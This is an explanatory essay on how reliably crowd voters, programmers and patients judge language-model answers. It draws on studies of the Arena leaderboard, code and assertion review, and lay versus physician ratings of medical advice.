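Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. A computer searches for the scores that best predict the votes. On the scale that the site displays,

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The scores can be read like the Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment, with a tie again counted as half a win. Leads add up, so if A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 points ahead of C, then A is 200 points ahead of C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair.

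Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that predicting votes between two models from their results against other models works less well when the two are closely related. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although the two models' results against other models implied only 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the problem mainly affects the predicted odds between closely related models.

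Arena also corrects for some of its voters' biases. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores, which it can do because it knows each answer's position and each model's maker. Errors that voters missed can't be identified from votes alone, so finding them requires an outside check.

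### The crowd and the graduate students

To compare crowd votes with expert votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles (the site's term for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The expert raters, graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote which. They were told to check facts carefully with tools such as search engines, and spent an average of three to five minutes on each battle.

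| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality. They report that crowd voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attribute most of this gap to crowd voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that had no single right answer.

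The gap averages about 14 points for the battles with Llama 2 and 1 point for those with GPT-3.5, where the crowd agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. This variation could be partly chance, because each percentage is based on at most 160 battles and has a margin of error of at least five to seven points.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles. Against Llama 2, its win rate was 81% with the crowd and 89% with the first expert. If every vote had picked a winner, two raters with those win rates would agree by chance in 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11, or about 75%, of battles, and the observed agreement was 72.8%. Under the same assumption, kappa ranges from −0.07 to 0.42 for the four crowd–expert comparisons, and is 0.51 and 0.16 for the two expert–expert ones. These kappa values are rough, because ties would lower chance agreement and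 raise them. But leaving ties aside, a person who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with each expert more often than the crowd did.

The check gives better support to the crowd's ranking. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each of its opponents, and the crowd's margins were smaller, as one would expect from raters who make more random errors. But GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than the other two models, so this result doesn't show that the crowd can rank models that are close in quality.

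It is also unclear how much the experts' knowledge mattered. Nothing suggests that the students had training in the subjects of the prompts, and they had a search engine and several minutes per battle, so they may have found more errors because they looked harder. The voters also had an advantage, since they wrote the prompts and knew what they wanted. When an expert and a voter disagree about which of two poems is better, the expert may have misjudged what the voter wanted.

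### A second check, with images

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for the part of the site where visitors ask about pictures. Four PhD students labelled 516 battles, drawn from all pairs of models instead of just two. The researchers fitted model scores separately to the students' votes and the visitors' votes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, and the two rankings 0.87. With the 17 models in VisionArena's set of battles, a rank correlation of 0.87 means a model's place typically differs by two or three between the rankings. Some of that difference is probably noise, since the students judged few battles per model.

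For item-level agreement, three of the experts labelled the same 100 battles.

| | Excluding ties | Including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and experts | 72% | 56% |
| Experts with one another | 77% | 59% |

Visitors agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other. The rates were within five points, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample of 100. But when ties are counted, PhD students disagreed about the same two answers 41% of the time, so on questions like these there is often no expert consensus for a lay rater to match.

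Two rankings can correlate highly even when one model's rank is far off. When Chou and colleagues added style features to the Bradley–Terry model, answer length had by far the most influence on votes, especially for captions and creative writing. InternVL2 was the highest-rated model with publicly available weights, which they attribute largely to the style of its answers rather than its ability.

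Both checks used models from 2023 and 2024. Arena now ranks models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose remaining errors are probably harder for a visitor to see, so the older agreement rates may not hold for them. Agreement also depends on the prompts. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge an older GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. When two models do about equally well on a prompt, raters' disagreements are mostly about taste.

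### The case against the crowd

Surge AI has criticised the leaderboard as a contest in looking impressive. The company sells ratings by expert humans, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable. It says it analysed 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it calls "wrong" in a heading.

Surge AI describes two of the votes. In one, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer got the scene right. In the other, according to the winning answer, a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a rectangular one of 9 by 13 inches. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so batter for the rectangular pan would be nearly twice what the round pan could hold. Anyone could have found these errors with a little arithmetic or a search.

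The 52% figure is much harder to interpret. Surge AI does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, how often its reviewers agreed with one another or how it counted ties. If ties counted as a separate verdict, its reviewers' 48% agreement with the votes can be compared with that of the PhD students in VisionArena, who agreed with 56% of votes and with one another only 59% of the time. Most of the disagreement could then be of the kind that also occurs between experts. If there were no ties, 48% would mean that the crowd did no better than chance. That would contradict both university checks and suggest that Surge AI had picked disputed votes or applied a very different standard.

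Surge AI's review shows that crowd voters sometimes choose a plainly false answer over a true one, as Chiang and colleagues had found, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often they do. For that, Surge AI would need to draw votes at random, have several reviewers judge each one independently, and report separately the battles in which one answer was factually wrong.

### Arena's own fact-check

Arena partly conceded the point about missed errors in a July 2026 post, which said that factuality is hard for people to evaluate and may not always show up in their votes. It had already offered "style control", a correction for the influence of length and formatting on votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that both measures address the worry that people will choose an answer full of false information because it is well presented.

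Arena fact-checks a random sample of battles. A program extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality. If only one answer contains checkable claims, it ties if they are true overall and loses if they are false. Arena checked more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 battles between models with web search. In the text battles, about 13% of claims were false.

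Across models, popularity with voters correlated only weakly with factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. This is the most direct evidence about current models, and it suggests that a high rank on the ordinary leaderboard is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

Experts would not necessarily order the models by factuality. The measure favours answers that assert little, and an expert would also mark down an answer that is true but useless. Arena calls the checks "very pedantic". Its optional combined ranking weights factuality at 25% and human votes at 75%, but the default ranking still uses votes alone.

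### Expert prompts and expert voters

In November 2025 the site, then called LMArena, added an expert ranking. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, this ranking includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. It can differ a lot from the general ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts, with 1460 and 1465 points. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 points and Grok had 1440, which implies that Opus would win about 65% of votes between the two.

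LMArena attributes such differences to the higher standards of experts. But it describes no check of anyone's credentials, and a later Arena help page defines the category by its prompts, which Arena says come from "expert contributors". A hard, technical prompt is some evidence that its writer knows the field, since laypeople seldom ask about the details of a statistical proof, but it is far from conclusive. A student can paste in an exam question without being able to mark the answer, and specialists often ask a model about things they don't know.

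The prompts alone might also explain the change in the ranking. GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 was slight on film recommendations and overwhelming on game programming, although the same AI judged both. Harder prompts can widen the gap between models even if the voters are no more skilled. To find out what expertise contributes, Arena would have to show the same expert prompts and answers to verified specialists and ordinary visitors, and compare their votes.

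### Removing a few votes

Even if the average voter is competent, the order at the top may depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the lead, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

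| Data | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | Expert-level raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a defeat is so improbable under the Bradley–Terry model that it lowers the favourite's score more than a defeat by a close rival would. A misclick can therefore affect the ranking more than a vote that reflects a voter's actual taste.

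This is a worst case, because losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Two were enough here only because the leaders were nearly tied. Basketball rankings show the same sensitivity, even though they are based on game results rather than votes. Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team.

Arena had already made a related argument in 2025, when it replied to a different critique, which concerned companies that privately test many versions of a model. The critics had submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena answered that the margins of error, about 20 points or more on each score, overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. By the same reasoning, the order of two nearly level models at the top of a ranking means little. Reporting margins of error does not entirely solve the problem,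 because in some of the arenas Huang and colleagues could remove a model from sole first place even when the ranking took those margins into account.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. The first explanation is doubtful because, when an AI replaced the human raters, changing the MT-Bench ranking still required removing 1.7% of the votes, several times the share for any of the Arena rankings. Most of the human raters were also graduate students. MT-Bench compares only six models and had a clearer leader. Its questions and choice of models probably explain more of its stability than its raters do.

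### Rising standards

Voters can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs in which neither model had changed, such as dated versions that a company keeps fixed, so that changes to the models could not explain a shift in verdicts on the same pair.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and for changes to the website. It also appeared among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address. The later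 newcomers arrived, the harsher they were on their first vote.

Choices between the two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model from the crowd's own votes, so this stability means that voters stayed consistent with one another, but it isn't evidence that they agreed with experts.

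Pairwise votes from different months can therefore be pooled with some confidence, unlike approval rates. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone who tracked only that figure would have concluded that the models had not improved. A developer who sets a quality threshold from last year's ratings, or compares a new model's approval rate with an old one's, would be misled in the same way.

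Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on the model. For 18 models, this reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

The votes don't show why people became harsher. Visitors may have begun to read more closely and catch more errors, which would lower their false approval rate and bring their judgements closer to a careful expert's. Or they may have come to expect more and begun to reject sound answers they once accepted, without getting any closer to the expert's judgements. The log contains neither the answers nor expert verdicts on them, so Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people who have used stronger or weaker models rate the same saved answers, some with known flaws.

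## Judging programming answers

Visitors to Arena can check a piece of code by running it, whereas they have to look up an answer about history. In principle, even a rater who can't read code could give a program an input and see whether the output is right.

### What running a program can miss

A test only shows how a program behaves on the inputs that someone tried. If a program gives a wrong result for 5% of possible inputs, three random inputs will all give right results about 86% of the time (0.95³), and it takes 59 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding the error. People also tend to try ordinary inputs rather than random ones, while many mistakes affect only unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a repeated number.

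*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. A language model wrote an assertion for it, a line of code that states what should be true of the result and raises an error if it isn't. The assertion works on both examples in the function's description, but the first list has no repeated numbers in either one. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the assertion rejects the correct result, a single 1, because it expects the 1 to appear twice. A tester who tried only the two examples would have approved the assertion.

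A tester also has to know what the right output is. This is easy for a short list but hard for a program that works out how species are related from their DNA. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, gave three models this task and had to write their own program to get the correct results. The models produced nine programs, and none passed all seven tests. This may be partly because the instructions asked for a score for "each pair of species", and some programs also compared a species with itself, such as a horse with a horse. Whether that is an error depends on what the person who asked for the program meant, which the test cannot determine.

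In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) analysed 86,726 samples of model-written code that failed to compile or crashed when run. A lay rater could notice such failures without understanding their cause. But the researchers also observed that generated code often lacks basic checks on its inputs or its use of memory. These faults don't show in normal use, because the program can work correctly until someone gives it an unexpected or malicious input.

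### Non-programmers and beginners

Code can also run without errors and still carry out a bad plan. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B analyse 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company, and let it revise each program until it ran. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science then looked for flaws in eight analyses. They saw a plain-language explanation of the method and results but not the code. The researchers had checked that each explanation described the code faithfully.

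A note on every task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8. Even so, the participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

In one task, the model had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but its program tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it looked for the best levels of advertising and other factors only within the range of the company's past levels, and nobody noticed. Most participants also missed that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, although a marketer would know about this kind of thing.

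Lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain these results, because people could notice many of the flaws without any. Participants also found some technical flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some of the participants' objections were also mistaken. For example, one manager thought that more of the data should be used to test a model than to train it.

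In a second survey, with 18 new participants and new analyses, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task with these steps found the flaw. When the explanation also listed alternative methods for each step, four of nine did. These groups are too small to show which format is better. No data analysts did the same tasks, so the study can't show how much better an expert would have done.

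Beginning programmers can read the code itself, but they may see what it should do instead of what it does. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory course. The students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code that a model had written for the same problem and predicted what it would output. They got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Half of the programs contained errors, and the students did significantly worse on those.

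One of the functions should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so that "cat, dog" becomes "god, tac". A faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, which gives "dog, cat". Students who assume that the code matches its description will predict "god, tac". Of the 32 students, 29 predicted the described output at least once when the code produced a different one, although the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code matched its description.

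A rater who reads code this way will approve a wrong program whenever its purpose is clear. Beginners can also reject good code because it looks strange to them. One student thought a function that called itself was a mistake, though this is a standard technique.

### Programmers with a few years' experience

Raters may become more critical as they gain experience. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ten programmers rate models' explanations of faults in student programs. Five of the programmers had one year's experience and five had three years'. The less experienced group gave higher ratings for readability, usefulness, conciseness, relevance and accuracy. The more experienced group distinguished more clearly between models, especially on conciseness and relevance.

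Xu and colleagues attribute this to critical thinking that develops with experience. But they used only cases in which the model had found the right fault, and the raters could see the corrected program, so the higher ratings don't show that the less experienced programmers missed errors. They may have been more generous, or found the explanations more useful because they had more to learn.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers notice wrong answers. In 2023, the researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. Two of the researchers refined their criteria until they reached a chance-corrected agreement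 of 0.83 on 20 answers, then divided the remaining answers between them.

Fifty-two percent of the answers contained incorrect information. Of these wrong answers, 54% had conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding the question, 36% had false statements, and only 28% had errors in their code. Some had more than one type of error. Running the code would therefore have missed many of the errors.

Twelve programmers with three to eight years' experience, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The answers had the same formatting and no indication of who wrote them. Participants could run code and search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. In 20 minutes, they judged answers to about five of the eight questions on average.

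Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those preferred answers contained misinformation. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so someone who picked its answers without regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 62.5% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT in only about 20 of the 56 comparisons, so the difference between 62.5% and 77% could be due to chance. But if they had been good at spotting errors, they should have preferred ChatGPT mainly when it was right, and the share of wrong answers should have been well below 62.5%.

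The 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers, although all of them had run code from at least one answer. Seven said that logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing its errors, but with 12 participants they could have detected only a strong one.

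Ten participants named correctness as a reason for their preferences, and on average participants rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21). Four also said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language. Programmers therefore respond to some of the same surface cues as crowdworkers, even when they are trying to judge whether an answer works.

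### Programmers judging assertions

As models write more code, some researchers have proposed that people review short assertions instead of whole programs. A computer can then check the assertions each time the program runs. This saves time, but it works only if programmers can tell a correct assertion from a wrong one.

Kaufman and Murali tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a series of short functions, each with a description and an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. They were asked to assume that the function worked and judge whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as wrong if it would reject at least one correct result. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

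They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but also approved 51% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly, so it was little help in deciding which approvals to trust.

By the same calculation as for a confident tone, approval from one of these programmers multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by 0.739 / 0.51, or about 1.45. If 80% of a model's assertions are correct, about 85% of those the programmer approves will be correct.

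The results behind these averages vary widely between functions. Kaufman and Murali report separate results for the three functions with the largest gaps in accuracy between correct and wrong assertions and the two with the smallest. The table shows these results converted into approval rates.

| What the function does | Approved the correct assertion | Approved the wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|
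| Finds the elements two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether brackets can be matched | 18% | 18% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |
| Checks whether one of three integers is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, the programmers approved correct and wrong assertions at nearly the same rate. They accepted most assertions about shared elements and rejected most about brackets, whether or not they were correct. They did much better on the last function, where the wrong assertion left out the requirement that all three numbers be integers. A reader can find this omission by comparing the assertion with the description point by point, but to find the error in the shared-elements assertion, they have to think of a list with a repeated number. Each assertion received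 about 14 judgements on average, so the percentages for individual assertions are rough.

To learn how programmers judge assertions, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more to think aloud as they did so. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail. But in 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. If a wrong assertion looks fine, a programmer who works this way may never try an example on which it fails. In the main experiment, participants who rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97.

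Kaufman and Murali found that natural-language comments on the assertions did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. They had preregistered a prediction that comments would help. Compared with exact comments, comments that left out part of what the assertion required lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42%. These incomplete comments also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment.

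The evidence for the rise in confidence (p = 0.005) is stronger than the evidence for the fall in accuracy (p = 0.037), since the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. All the comments described what an assertion does, so the result is weak evidence about critiques that point out possible mistakes.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, showed 173 programmers an AI-written solution to a JavaScript problem, with or without AI-written comments. They measured adoption by how closely each participant's final code resembled the solution. The comments affected adoption regardless of the participants' programming expertise. This could be reasonable, since comments can make code easier to use.

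### Experience and knowledge of the code

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions made participants more accurate. But many of Zi and colleagues' students couldn't follow the code at all, often because it used features of Python they had never seen. Training probably helps a great deal until a person can read the language. After that, how well they know the particular program may matter more.

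Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how familiarity with a program affects code review by having the same people review three programs they knew to different degrees. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. They wrote one short Java program themselves and another with the help of a language model. For the third, they only read a description of the task. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the first two programs and five in a finished version of the third, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants knew the code contained errors but could not run it.

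| Program | Errors found | Average time per error | Share of marks that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

The participants' general skill was the same in all three rows, so the differences come mainly from how well they knew the code. When they had not seen the code before, they missed a third of the errors and more often marked correct code as wrong. People who rate a model's answers, including professional programmers, have usually not seen the code before either.

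Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs, and for 34% of those they found in programs they had written with the model. The researchers had planted the errors in programs that had already passed a set of tests, so authors might notice that the code had changed. They could not notice a mistake that was there from the start in this way, so knowing the code may help less with a model's own mistakes than with planted ones.

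Years of experience were a poor guide to who would do well. Among people who rated their programming skill equally, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per error. Each extra point of self-rated skill, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 37% less time. It may be better to measure skill directly. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a study of how to explain error messages, notes that self-reported experience may not capture the ability to interpret such messages and repair code. It instead uses 56 multiple-choice questions, written for the study, on reading code, finding faults and choosing repairs.

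Experienced programmers may also prefer a less correct program for good reasons. Szych and Schwerk asked ten volunteers, mostly experienced IT employees, to review one program from each of the three models in the study and say which they would choose to work on. Six chose Claude Opus 4's program, which had passed two of the seven tests, and four chose DeepSeek-V3's, which had passed five. An automatic check of code quality gave both programs the top grade for security, reliability and maintainability, but flagged 11 possible weaknesses in how Claude's code was written and six in DeepSeek's.

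The reviewers' preference may have been reasonable, since they answered questions about structure, comments and ease of use, and a clearly written program with more errors may be easier to repair than a confusing one with fewer. Ten people are also too few to establish a general pattern. But a developer who used these votes to decide which model writes more correct code would have ranked the two models wrongly.

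## Judging medical answers

Patients can't safely test doubtful advice the way a programmer can run a doubtful program. Few medical questions have an answer key either, so researchers usually take physicians' judgement as the reference standard. The lay raters in their studies are members of the public or patients. Someone who has lived with a disease for years may know a lot about it, but rarely has the training to check a diagnosis or a dose.

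Studies often ask lay raters and physicians different questions. Physicians tend to rate accuracy and safety, while patients rate empathy, usefulness or trust. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, none of them a randomised trial. Eight measured empathy, and only two measured trust. When patients like an answer that physicians find inaccurate, the two groups may not be disagreeing, because each judged something different.

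### Accuracy

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay readers notice inaccurate medical answers. They took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians voted "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers classed an answer as high in accuracy if nobody voted "no" and at most two voted "maybe", and as low in accuracy if most votes were "maybe" or "no". By this definition, 44% of the AI answers were low in accuracy.

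The researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. In the second experiment, 96 participants passed the screening. Each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who wrote the answers. The pairs came from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

| Answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) |
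|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, although none of these differences was significant. If every low-accuracy answer is counted as wrong, readers approved 87% of the wrong AI answers and 95% of the good ones. A typical reader's approval is therefore almost no guide to accuracy. Of GPT-3's original 150 answers, 56% were high in accuracy, and the share would be about 58% among those that a typical reader approved.

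Length can't explain these ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Clarity may explain some of them, since participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and several of the published examples are terse and full of typing errors. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which sounds reasonable to a reader who doesn't know the cause.

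The 87% figure probably overstates how many errors the readers accepted, because an answer with four "maybe" votes counted as low in accuracy even though no physician had called it wrong. The physicians who cast these votes also seem to have been biased against AI. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers, knowing the source of each answer, and scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. The lay readers may therefore have been right that GPT-3's answers were about as good overall as those on HealthTap, but they were poor at telling its better answers from its worse ones.

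In a Chinese study, patients and physicians reached opposite conclusions about accuracy. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 263 questions from a book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic intestinal conditions. Three specialists and three patients compared the book's answers, nearly all written by doctors, with answers from GPT-3.5.

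| Quality | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Doctors' answers better (p = 0.02) | ChatGPT's answers better (p < 0.001) |
| Completeness | ChatGPT's answers better (p < 0.001) | ChatGPT's answers better (p < 0.001) |
| Empathy | No difference (p = 0.70) | Doctors' answers better (p = 0.003) |
| Overall quality | No difference (p = 0.09) | No difference (p = 0.88) |

The average accuracy scores across all six raters were almost identical, at 4.11 for the doctors' answers and 4.12 for ChatGPT's, because the two groups' opposite preferences cancelled out. A study that mixes patients and physicians in one panel can miss such a disagreement.

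Patients may have taken completeness as a sign of accuracy. Scores for completeness and accuracy were closely correlated (0.76 for ChatGPT's answers), and both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete. This is only a guess, because the correlation combines all six raters, and the more complete answers may also have been more accurate.

The evidence that physicians preferred the doctors' answers for accuracy is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Yan and colleagues treated another difference, with p = 0.03, as non-significant because they had run many tests, and the physicians' preference may not be significant after the same correction. The three physicians also co-wrote the study, and two evaluators said they could recognise the two styles. With only three people in each group, one unusual patient could account for much of the patients' result.

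### Harmful advice

A mostly accurate answer can still contain harmful advice. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where patients consult specialists and compared the specialists' answers with GPT-4's. Sixty-four patients and 15 physicians, three for each of five specialties, rated the answers.

Patients and physicians both preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of the website's specialists. Patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the specialists' 2.98. Physicians rated them 4.51 and 3.55 for correctness. They flagged potential harm in about 5% of their judgements of ChatGPT's answers and 16.6% of their judgements of the specialists' answers. Patients who chose the source they found more useful would also have chosen the one physicians considered safer.

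Of the 100 ChatGPT answers, 16 were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician. Physicians rated these answers as less useful than the others (3.93 compared with 4.59) and less correct, but patients rated them just as highly for usefulness and empathy. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming and conclude that patients can't recognise such dangers themselves. Recognising the danger in one answer required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm raise the risk of cancer, which few patients could be expected to know.

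But the physicians also rarely flagged the same answers as one another. Of the 16 flagged answers, 15 were flagged by only one of the three physicians who read them. The physicians raised 17 flags in 300 judgements. If two physicians each flagged that share of answers at random, they would give the same verdict on 89.3% of answers. The actual rate of agreement was also 89.3%, so kappa is about zero. With so few flags this estimate is very uncertain, but it is no evidence that the physicians shared a view of which answers were dangerous.

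The drop in physicians' usefulness ratings also results partly from the method, because the physician who flagged an answer also rated it. One low rating per flagged answer could produce the whole drop. If the other two physicians found the flagged answers as useful as the rest, the physician who flagged them must have given them about 2.6 on average. No patient had flagged the answers, and nobody asked the patients to look for harm.

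### Satisfaction and trust

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether lay people are more satisfied with replies that clinicians rate more highly. The study used 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. Six clinicians rated the information quality and empathy of the original replies and of replies from GPT-4 and Stanford's own GPT system. Thirty volunteers then rated their satisfaction with the original replies and with the Stanford system's replies, which the clinicians had rated best.

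The volunteers were more satisfied with the AI replies (3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.05), but their satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' ratings. Volunteers were most satisfied with AI replies about cardiology, while clinicians rated those about endocrinology highest for quality and empathy.

This is weak evidence of a mismatch between satisfaction and quality. Satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error, and the comparison covers only three specialties. The correlation between the two ratings of each reply would show whether satisfaction tracks quality.

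The AI's replies probably did better partly because the clinicians' were so short, averaging 254 characters (about two sentences) compared with 1,471 for the AI. The volunteers were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but the length of AI replies made no significant difference. Readers may dislike very brief replies but care little about length beyond a certain point. The volunteers were also not the patients who wrote the messages, and a brief reply may be enough for someone who has just seen the clinician.

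*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, notes that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared several aspects of lay and expert opinion on answers from more recent models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay raters scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

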